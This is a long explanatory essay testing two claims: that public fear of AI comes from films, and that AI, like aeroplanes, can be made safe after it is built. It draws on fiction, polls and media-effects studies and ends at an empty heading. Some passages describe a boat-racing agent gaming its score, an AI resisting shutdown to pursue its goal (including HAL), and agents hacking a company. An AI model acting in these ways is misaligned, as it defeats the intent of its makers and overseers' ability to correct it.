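# Science fiction, public fear of AI, and the comparison with early aviation

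## Two claims about AI risk: that fear comes from films, and that safety can come later

Two claims recur in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that people fear AI because they have watched films about killer robots and know little of the technical evidence. The other is that engineers built aeroplanes first and made them safe later, and can do the same with AI. People use both claims, sometimes in the same conversation, to calm worry about AI, and neither claim depends on how any particular AI system works.

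They did so in February 2016, when Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, came to Berlin. On 25 February he received the first Axel Springer Award from the German publisher Axel Springer (Reuters, *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg Goes On Charm Offensive In Germany*, Fortune, 2016). Around the same time he gave a long interview to Mathias Döpfner, Springer's chief executive, which the newspaper Welt am Sonntag printed on 28 February. *Fragile Verträglichkeit* (Lilienthal, 2016), a lecture on Silicon Valley's dealings with the press, counted the visit as part of a charm offensive aimed at European publishers and regulators.

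In the interview, Zuckerberg called Elon Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical". Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had written in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner that November with several of Facebook's AI researchers and executives, who argued with him but failed to change his mind. Zuckerberg told Döpfner that machines serve people by default and should continue to do so "unless we really mess something up". According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a short report of the interview, he also argued that chess computers beat human players because people designed them to be that good.

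Döpfner, the interviewer, asked whether the danger was a science fiction fantasy. Zuckerberg replied that people built planes first and then took care of flight safety.

He had given a different reason for calm at a trade show that same week. "We're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works," he told the audience, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016), and most AI of the day only recognised patterns such as faces and voices. Unlike the claims about films and aeroplanes, this one was about the machines of 2016, so it weakens as machines improve.

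### The two arguments

Neither man set out a full argument, and a newspaper interview is no place to expect one. Filled in, the fear-from-fiction argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public fear of AI comes mainly from fiction, above all from films about killer robots.
2. Writers and directors invent their machines to make a good story, so the stories are no evidence of how real AI will behave.
3. A fear with no evidence behind it should carry no weight in decisions about a technology.
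4. Therefore, people who make decisions about AI can discount the public's fear of it.

The build-first argument has different materials:

1. People built aeroplanes before they knew how to make them safe, and learned to make them safe from experience, crashes included.
2. Had they insisted on safety first, they would have lost the aeroplane or waited much longer for it, and its benefits outweighed the harm done on the way.
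3. AI resembles the aeroplane in the respects that made this order of work succeed.
4. Therefore, developers should build AI first and make it safe through experience.

The premise about benefits matters a good deal to people who argue this way. In a live video in 2017, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", arguing that panic so early could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care.

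The two arguments are independent. If most people who fear AI got that fear from their own jobs or the news, the fear-from-fiction argument would lose its first premise, but the history of aviation would be unaffected. The public might also have taken its fear from *The Terminator* even if AI differs from the aeroplane in an important way, such as a serious failure leaving nobody able to learn from it.

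The two claims are also slightly in tension. Early aeroplanes killed people, so anyone who offers them as the model for AI accepts that AI will probably do some harm before it becomes safe. Someone who calls the danger a fantasy doesn't accept this. The conclusion about public fear concerns only how much weight the fear should have, not whether AI is dangerous. Readers can judge the premises one at a time using surveys of what people fear, experiments on how stories affect audiences, and the record of how flying became safe.

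### A short history of the fiction

Stories about thinking machines are much older than computers, and helpful machines appear in them as early as dangerous ones. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, starts with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants that can think and speak and that serve him faithfully. In other legends he also made Talos, which the report calls the first killer robot. Talos was a bronze giant that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates.

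The word "robot" came much later, from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first performed in January 1921. Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef. *Robota* is Czech for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh, not metal, and assembles them rather like cars. They do the world's work until they revolt and kill every human but one, a builder they spare because he works with his hands. Within about two years the play had been translated into thirty languages. Čapek was disappointed that critics took it for a pessimistic work, often a new *Frankenstein*. He saw it as partly comic, with a hopeful ending in which two robots fall in love.

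Four films have done most to fix the later picture:

- In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills nearly all of its crew. HAL is science fiction's most famous thinking machine in the view of Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*.
- In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network has started a nuclear war, and sends a machine in human shape back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.
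- In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep human beings in a simulated world and use their bodies as a source of power.
- In *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer has to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, has a mind like ours. She plays on his attraction to her, escapes and leaves him locked in.

Science fiction also had friendly machines throughout. The robot boy Mighty Atom, whom English readers know as Astro Boy, was the hero of a Japanese comic from 1952 to 1968. *Star Wars* (1977) had R2-D2 and C-3PO, and Pixar made a film about the robot WALL-E in 2008. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a whole civilisation. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with Japanese fiction, where a robot is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. In that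 week of February 2016, Inverse's *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts the Future of the Internet* likened the AI Zuckerberg was building for himself to J.A.R.V.I.S., the helpful computer in the *Iron Man* films.

According to the Royal Society's report, menacing machines come to mind first, at least in the English-speaking West, partly because stories need conflict, and a perfect world makes for a dull plot. Money is another reason it gives. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that studios approve new films on the strength of past ones. Many British news outlets then illustrate stories about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

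In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a life free of work comes with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope that AI will satisfy our desires comes with the fear that people will no longer need each other. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people keep control of the machine.

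### Three kinds of feared machine

People who argue about "killer robots" often have different machines in mind. The phrase can refer to at least three things: a robot that hates people, a weapon that chooses its own targets, or a capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A good answer to concerns about one may not address concerns about another.

The robot that hates people is a figure from plays and films. Radius, one of the more advanced robots in Čapek's play, declares that he hates humans and wants to rule. Someone would have to give a machine something like resentment for it to feel this way, so Zuckerberg's remark that machines serve us by default looks like a fair reply. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of these stories, doubts that they were ever about technology. In a passage that Reviews in History quotes, she argues that tales of robot uprisings "reflect much older accounts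 of intelligent people being used as tools". On that reading, the robot's hatred represents that of a slave.

**A weapon that chooses its own targets** and attacks them without human control does not need feelings or great intelligence. Arms policy campaigners also call it a killer robot. It can do terrible harm while working as designed, and it raises questions about who deploys it, against whom, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The shared name causes confusion. Metz's article has "killer robots" in its headline, but it gives autonomous weapons only one sentence, along with some lines on the 4,000 Google employees who protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon. Nearly all the rest is about superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink people.

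**The system with an unintended goal** is the least like a film and the hardest to picture. For example, OpenAI, an AI laboratory that Musk helped to found in 2015, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and encouraged it to win as many points as it could. The program won points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. It did this without rebelling, because its makers wanted good racing but had given it a score to raise, and it could raise the score without racing well.

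In a video game the mistake is harmless, but the warnings concern a far more capable system with the same fault, acting in the real world. Even without malice, such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach its goal once off. Zuckerberg's "unless we really mess something up" allows for this case, since a badly chosen goal would be that kind of mistake. By 2018 he was telling the United States Congress that many AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand".

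Researchers described this danger before any of the four films existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The films came too late to have given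 either man the idea, but *R.U.R.* could have, since both were young enough to have grown up with it.

Fiction and warnings about AI overlap in other ways. HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect him and gives the importance of the mission as his reason, so he is closer to the boat program than to Radius, though he is usually remembered as a villain. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that they also let the public reason about which scenarios are plausible.

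When researchers warn of existential risk from AI, they mostly have in mind the capable system with an unintended goal. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, such as any say over their own affairs. Heil, introducing an interview with the German novelist Karl von Wendt, describes the danger from uncontrollable AI in the same two parts and says that for a long time it was a subject only for science fiction. The term refers to how bad and lasting an outcome would be, not to a type of machine. An autonomous weapon could in principle cause such an outcome too, but warnings about those weapons usually concern war and the laws of war. Other researchers worry more about biased decisions, privacy and fragile digital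 infrastructure, which involve none of the three machines. The Royal Society feared that talk of humanoid robots could draw attention away from these problems.

AI researchers have long disagreed about how seriously to take the unintended goal. The writer Sam Harris had argued that a race towards AI might leave too little time to make it safe. At a conference in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that this was "something you have made up". Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, added that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Etzioni's claim was too sweeping even then. Metz, who reported the exchange, also quoted Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, as saying of the systems his field was building that "we cannot understand their impact". Demis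 Hassabis, who led the AI laboratory DeepMind, thought both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme, and wanted researchers to prepare while things were still quiet.

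## What surveys show people fear about AI

The first premise of the fear-from-fiction argument is that the public's fear of AI comes mainly from fiction. Surveys can test part of this premise. If most people who worry about AI are worried about things that happen in no famous film, films are unlikely to be the main source. The surveys need careful reading, though, because pollsters measure several different things that newspapers call fear.

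Two headlines from the autumn of 2026 described more fear than the polls behind them measured. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) took its figure from a question with answers running from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported on a poll about how large the risk from AI is. A person can think a risk is large, or be somewhat concerned about it, without being terrified.

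### Four meanings of fear

Surveys most often measure fear of AI by naming the topic and asking people to rate their concern on a scale. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults in March 2026 "How concerned are you about AI", and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. In the same survey, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI, so at least 15% were both concerned and excited. The most common answer was "somewhat concerned", at 42%, which is a mild answer.

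Emotion is harder to measure with a scale. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, asking them to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. They sorted the replies under 92 headings, including "AI takes over", and then into the four groups named in the title. A single reply could be classed as both exciting and worrying.

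People can think a danger likely without fearing it, and how high they rank it depends on their other worries. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because voters who take the danger seriously may still choose two other issues, such as rent and health care.

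Pollsters can keep these measures apart by asking about each. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about how worried they were about AI, how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and within 50 years, and whether they supported a pause in some AI research. Most polls for the news media have room for only one or two such questions.

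### The American polls of autumn 2026

These polls followed an alarming summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By mid-September, Musk and the heads of two leading AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were calling for slower AI development.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the fullest results. It came out on 30 September under the same title as the March survey. The pollsters reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). When asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the total of 73% reported in headlines. Another 25% were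 not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The question about survival leaves open how the threat would arise. People could answer "very concerned" whether they expect terrorists to design a disease with AI or machines to revolt. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two kinds of threat, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12% had no opinion. A forced choice ranks the two fears without measuring how strong either is, so many people may hold both.

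The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. People who fear misuse of AI may therefore have company executives in mind as well as criminals, though Quinnipiac did not ask who they thought would misuse it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, shows a similar mixture of views. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also worried that AI might take jobs, but were hopeful about the scientific advances it could bring.

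The London firm Public First ran Politico's poll online from 13 to 15 September with 2,064 American adults and a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total, 63%, is more than twice the 27% who had called extinction likely in The Argument's poll in early June. The summer's news may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more, because a moderate risk can be well short of likely. Without the people who chose "moderate", Politico's figure falls to 37%.

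Such judgements may come partly from the warnings of AI leaders. In the same poll, about half of the respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who hears the head of an AI company call his own product dangerous has a reason to worry that does not come from science fiction.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. Supporters of both parties grew up with much the same films, so films presumably don't explain the gap. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has played down the danger, and some of his voters may have adopted his view.

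The best source for how fears of AI rank against other fears is the annual survey of Americans by Chapman University in California. The 2026 data were collected in the spring, before the summer's incidents. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI harming the environment came just after high medical bills, which were 18th. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were also in the top 25. The AI fears that Marketplace lists concern institutions and everyday life, and do not include machines that kill people.

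### How fast people want AI to develop

Large majorities want AI to develop more slowly, but the share who would stop it depends on the options pollsters offer. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that a pause would reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose the strictest, to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. Some who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

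*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The question did not propose a policy, and people can think AI is moving too fast but oppose every proposal for slowing it, so the 64% figure measures unease about the pace more than support for a law.

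About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many thought the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that losing control of AI was "once the stuff of science fiction" and is now a more pressing concern. They also quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose first worry is jobs, including his own. He pictures self-driving trucks running on the I-35 motorway day and night.

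Theusch is less typical than he sounds. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Evidently, many people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs aren't worried about losing theirs.

### Worry outside the United States

Americans are unusually negative about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to how people feel elsewhere. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup and Microsoft survey of people's emotions towards AI in 37 countries. Negative emotions outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worry was also high in Britain, Canada, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands and New Zealand. He suggested that people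 who are already stressed may carry that mood into their answers, but Gallup's data cannot separate general stress from feelings about AI.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that Hollywood films are enough to make people afraid of AI. Those films play almost everywhere, so the fear should be more evenly spread. A defender of the argument could answer that people in other countries also have friendlier machines in their own stories, as in Japan. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because the survey measured emotions and use of AI but not what people had watched.

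Frequent AI users tended to worry less in both the Gallup and Chapman surveys. Diego-Rosell pointed out that nobody knows which is the cause, since using AI may calm people, or calm people may be readier to use it. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, however, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Some will have overstated their knowledge, but the result still does not fit well with the idea that worried people know little about AI beyond what they have seen in films.

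### Eight stories about AI, before ChatGPT

All of these polls come from a time when people could use AI every day. A survey from before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 shows what the public feared when most of its ideas about AI had to come from sources other than daily use. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel. All respondents who had heard of AI saw eight one-sentence statements in random order, one for each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and other writing.

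People rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. People also rated how likely each statement was to come true on a similar scale, and only scores of 8 to 10 counted as "likely".

| What AI might do | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 51% | 8% | 35% |
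| Cater to our desires so well that we prefer it to human company | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 21% | 25% | 19% |
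| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 13% | 29% | 48% |

Only the last two statements drew more excitement than concern. Cave and colleagues had meant the smarter weapons and the perfect friend as hopes, but the public disliked both. The top two statements, about AI replacing people at work or as company, worried more people than the statement about computers becoming more powerful than us. It is impossible to tell how much of the concern in the first row is about jobs, because the researchers intended that statement to be mainly about work but, as they admit, included relationships and socialising by an oversight.

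Before showing the statements, Cave and colleagues asked people to explain AI as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, 42% described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Films may partly explain the mentions of robots, since a robot is easier to film than a program, but robotics and AI also overlap as fields. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and all the titles they gave were films or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice. The researchers thought these numbers too small to support a conclusion, and people can pick up an idea from a film without remembering where it came from.

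Among people on lower incomes and with less education, 39% had heard the story of machines overtaking us, against 47% of better-off and better-educated people. This surprised the researchers, because the first group makes up much of the readership of the tabloids, which print pictures of the Terminator.

### A question with films in it

Around the same time, the software-testing company SQS polled 2,000 British adults about robots. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, SQS first reminded them that films and television series "portray intelligent robots who malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away they felt we were from the technology in the films. The answers were given as likelihoods, with 45% choosing "likely", 17% "very likely" and 9% "very unlikely". The headline was that 62% of Britons believed killer robots would become reality.

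The question can't support that headline. "How far away" refers to time, not likelihood, and "the technology" could mean robots that kill people or just robots as clever as the ones on the screen. Someone who expected engineers to build a convincing and perfectly safe humanoid one day could reasonably have answered "likely".

SQS blamed the public's negative view on productions such as *Westworld*, *I, Robot* and *Humans*. But its question had just prompted people to think of such stories, so their answers are not evidence that they already had them in mind. The answers also don't suggest that the worried people knew less about AI, since the 62% figure rose to 72% among those who said they understood AI and took an interest in it.

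The statement about computers becoming more powerful than us is a useful comparison because it mentions no films, robots or killing. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. It measures belief in a broad claim about power, and a computer that runs the banks might count as more powerful than us without harming anyone. SQS, by contrast, measured how close the world of the films seems to people who are thinking about films. *Appendix B*, a questionnaire from GovAI, which researches AI governance, defines harm from AI as intended or unintended consequences that damage people, the economy and the environment. It lists this harm with water crises, food crises and epidemics. This wording measures how AI compares with other global dangers, and it covers unemployment as well as extinction.

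The films are not the only possible reason for the gap between 62% and 30%. The surveys used different statements, and SQS counted everyone who said "likely" or "very likely", while Cave and colleagues counted only the top three points of a ten-point scale. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the films by randomly assigning people to read or not read the sentence about killer robots before the question, then comparing the two groups' answers.

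Some evidence suggests that concern about AI is less easily swayed than the SQS poll implies. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end humanity, straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this had primed people. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 adult citizens, moving the question about a pause later and dropping one about AI overtaking human intelligence. The result was more or less the same. In a 2018 trial run with 1,300 Americans, Kelley and colleagues defined AI in one version of the questionnaire but not in the other, and the later answers were much alike. Neither test involved killer robots, so a vivid film scene might still change people's answers.

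### How far the fears match the films

The fear that people will misuse AI is a poor match for science fiction. In *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the machines do harm on their own, whereas the largest group in Quinnipiac's September poll worried more about people using AI to do harm. The March poll found 51% opposed to the military using AI to select targets and 36% in favour. That is a fear of killer robots as arms campaigners use the term, meaning machines with a human commander behind them. Distrust of the powerful also appears in the British survey. Nearly 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?", and some blamed companies or governments that never listen.

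The fear of losing jobs to AI has some basis in fiction, since the robots in Čapek's 1920 play take over the world's work and later the world itself. But people hardly need fiction to imagine a machine replacing them, and Theusch based his picture of driverless trucks on the road he knows. Among the AI fears in Chapman's list, the one about the political process ranks highest, yet none of the famous films is about an election.

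Loss of control is the fear that closely matches science fiction. A third of Americans worry more about autonomous agents than about human misuse, and most told CBS News that they worried about AI acting on its own. But researchers have warned of the same thing since Turing, and by September 2026 it was in the news, so a fear that resembles a film may have come from elsewhere. Polls sometimes don't separate these sources. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts people's reasons for calling AI unsafe under headings such as misinformation, malicious use, job losses, privacy and "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario". The last heading would include both people who had read Turing and people who had only seen the film.

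Surveys of this kind cannot rule out that films make AI seem sinister in a general way, and that people find respectable reasons for their unease afterwards. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several well-known films about AI, which leaves few people to compare the viewers with. Researchers therefore need experiments, in which they decide who watches what, to find out whether a film changes anybody's mind.

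## Does watching science fiction make people more afraid of AI?

Some researchers have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. Others have run experiments with films, stories or reminders of them. Most of these studies found no general rise in fear of AI or opposition to it, and in several surveys keen viewers were friendlier to AI and robots than other people. The exceptions are mainly among devoted fans, and most of the research predates ChatGPT.

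### How a film might change a belief

The oldest explanation is cultivation, a theory that the communication scholar George Gerbner developed for television. It holds that long exposure to a medium moves people's beliefs towards what the medium usually portrays. Heavy viewers see the same kinds of people and events so often that they come to believe the real world is like the one on television, though no single programme has much effect. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers have applied the theory to single genres and expect stronger effects there.

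Cultivation theory therefore predicts that the more science fiction people watch, the closer their view of AI should be to the genre's usual view. That means more fear only if the genre usually portrays AI as a threat, and it is not obvious that viewers see it that way. In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans which images they associated with AI in entertainment (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Respondents chose helpful robots most often (647 times), followed by killer robots (527).

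Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, works faster. An absorbed viewer pictures the events, feels with the characters and has little attention left to question the story's assumptions. On this account, how absorbing a film is matters more than how many hours someone watches. A light viewer absorbed in *Ex Machina* could change more than a heavy viewer who has it on while cooking, and a friendly robot should influence people as easily as a murderous one. Science fiction may be at a disadvantage, though. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but used it less than information from an everyday story.

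Films may affect poll answers through ease of recall. People don't review everything they know before answering. They rely on what comes to mind first, which tends to be things they have seen often or recently. If films work like this, a reminder of the Terminator just before a question about AI should make the answers more fearful. Heavy viewers of science fiction should react more strongly because they have more to remember, while light viewers should react only if they know the famous scenes. The effect might also fade within minutes, in which case it would change poll answers without making people much more afraid in the long run.

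Science fiction should have the most influence on people who have few other sources of information about the technology. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* (2011) makes this argument about robots. The personal robots that people bought at the time were mostly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys, nothing like the humanoids on screen, so their ideas about robots probably came largely from popular culture and the media. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that category is too broad to show how much came from films.

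### The "killer robots" label

In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested ease of recall on autonomous weapons, a subject where films seem especially likely to matter. Opponents of a ban on these weapons accuse campaigners of using Hollywood's killer robots to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter also described the experiment for general readers in Good Authority, a political science website.

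They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether attitudes changed when the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of hit films and franchises, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about weapons, as a reminder of the films, and half got it afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that people supported a campaign for a ban equally, whichever name she used. Her explanation was that people find killer robots scary whatever they are called.

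People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first, an effect that appeared only among the most devoted fans. This is roughly what ease of recall predicts for people who remember many films. A passing mention of killer robots had no measurable effect on everyone else, who make up most of the public.

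The reminder probably did harden fans' opposition to the weapons, because it was randomly assigned. The evidence that years of watching science fiction did the same is weaker, because fans chose to watch it. Whatever drew them to it, such as an interest in war or a distrust of authority, may also have turned them against the weapons.

Opposition is also different from fear. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most raised moral, philosophical or tactical worries about letting a machine decide to kill. Many soldiers and lawyers hold such objections without expecting a robot uprising.

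### The same people, six months apart

In the largest study of the question, Brewer and colleagues had NORC interview a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. NORC reinterviewed 1,205 of them between 21 September and 2 October, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

In the March interview, 1,936 people said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer about science and technology, and 554 mentioned robots. About 11% named science fiction. *The Terminator* and Skynet, its military network, came up most often, but only 35 people named either. About 13% gave what the researchers call a Pandora's box answer, in which AI escapes control and does great harm. Most of them didn't mention science fiction (only 1% of the sample did both), although many wrote only a word or two and may have had more in mind.

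Naturally, people who watched more science fiction were likelier to name it. The published article makes this look like an enormous effect, with an odds ratio of 10.02. Viewing had four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, so that ratio would multiply the odds of naming science fiction by ten at each step and by about a thousand from bottom to top. The figure is almost certainly a slip. The article gives a regression coefficient of .28 for the same result, and an odds ratio is the exponential of its coefficient:

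e^0.28 ≈ 1.32

The number 10.02 is close to the expected Wald statistic (a measure of statistical strength) for this result, so it was probably reported in the wrong place. With the correct ratio, the odds rise by about a third at each step and somewhat more than double over the whole range.

Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. This gap can't be attributed to the films, because fans differ from other people in many ways. Once Brewer and colleagues accounted for education, income, sex, deference to scientists and a dozen other factors, watching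 science fiction no longer predicted higher or lower support. Naming science fiction when asked about AI didn't predict support either.

The second interview allowed a better test. The researchers predicted each person's support in September from their support in March, their habits and their background, to see which habits predicted a change in support. Each step up the scale for following technology news predicted an increase of about .10, at a time when coverage of AI was more often hopeful than alarming. Each step up the scale for viewing science fiction predicted an increase of only .02, with a standard error of .03. That estimate is fairly precise, but it leaves room for an average fall of perhaps an eighth of a point between the least and the most frequent viewers, on a scale four points long.

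An average near zero can hide opposite effects in different people, and here it seems to have done so. Brewer and colleagues found that what went with viewing depended on two other habits. Statisticians call this an interaction. The coefficient for viewing combined with news was +.06, and the coefficient for viewing combined with talking about technology was −.09. Together with the .02 for viewing alone, they give the predicted change in support for one more step of viewing:

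.02 + (.06 × news) − (.09 × talk)

Following the news and talking about technology are each scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step up in viewing adds .20 for a person who follows the news daily and never talks about technology, but subtracts .25 for a person who talks about technology daily and ignores the news. For a person with average habits, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving about .01 per step, which is why viewing on its own appeared to have no effect.

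The levels of support that the researchers predicted for September show the same pattern:

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

The 1.77 in the bottom row is the strongest evidence in the panel for blaming films. Fans who often talked about technology became less supportive of AI. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening machines make better conversation than helpful ones, so fans keep talking about Skynet. They made no prediction about this combination beforehand, and nobody recorded the conversations. They did predict the result for news, reasoning that favourable coverage would lead fans to dismiss the menacing machines as far-fetched.

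Both interactions are small, and the researchers warn against making too much of them. Adding them and a third interaction, between news and talk, raised the model's explained variation in September attitudes from 48.5% to 49.3%. People who talk about technology a lot also tend to read about it, and for someone at the top of both scales, one more step of viewing comes with a fall of only .07.

### Keen viewers are often the calmer ones

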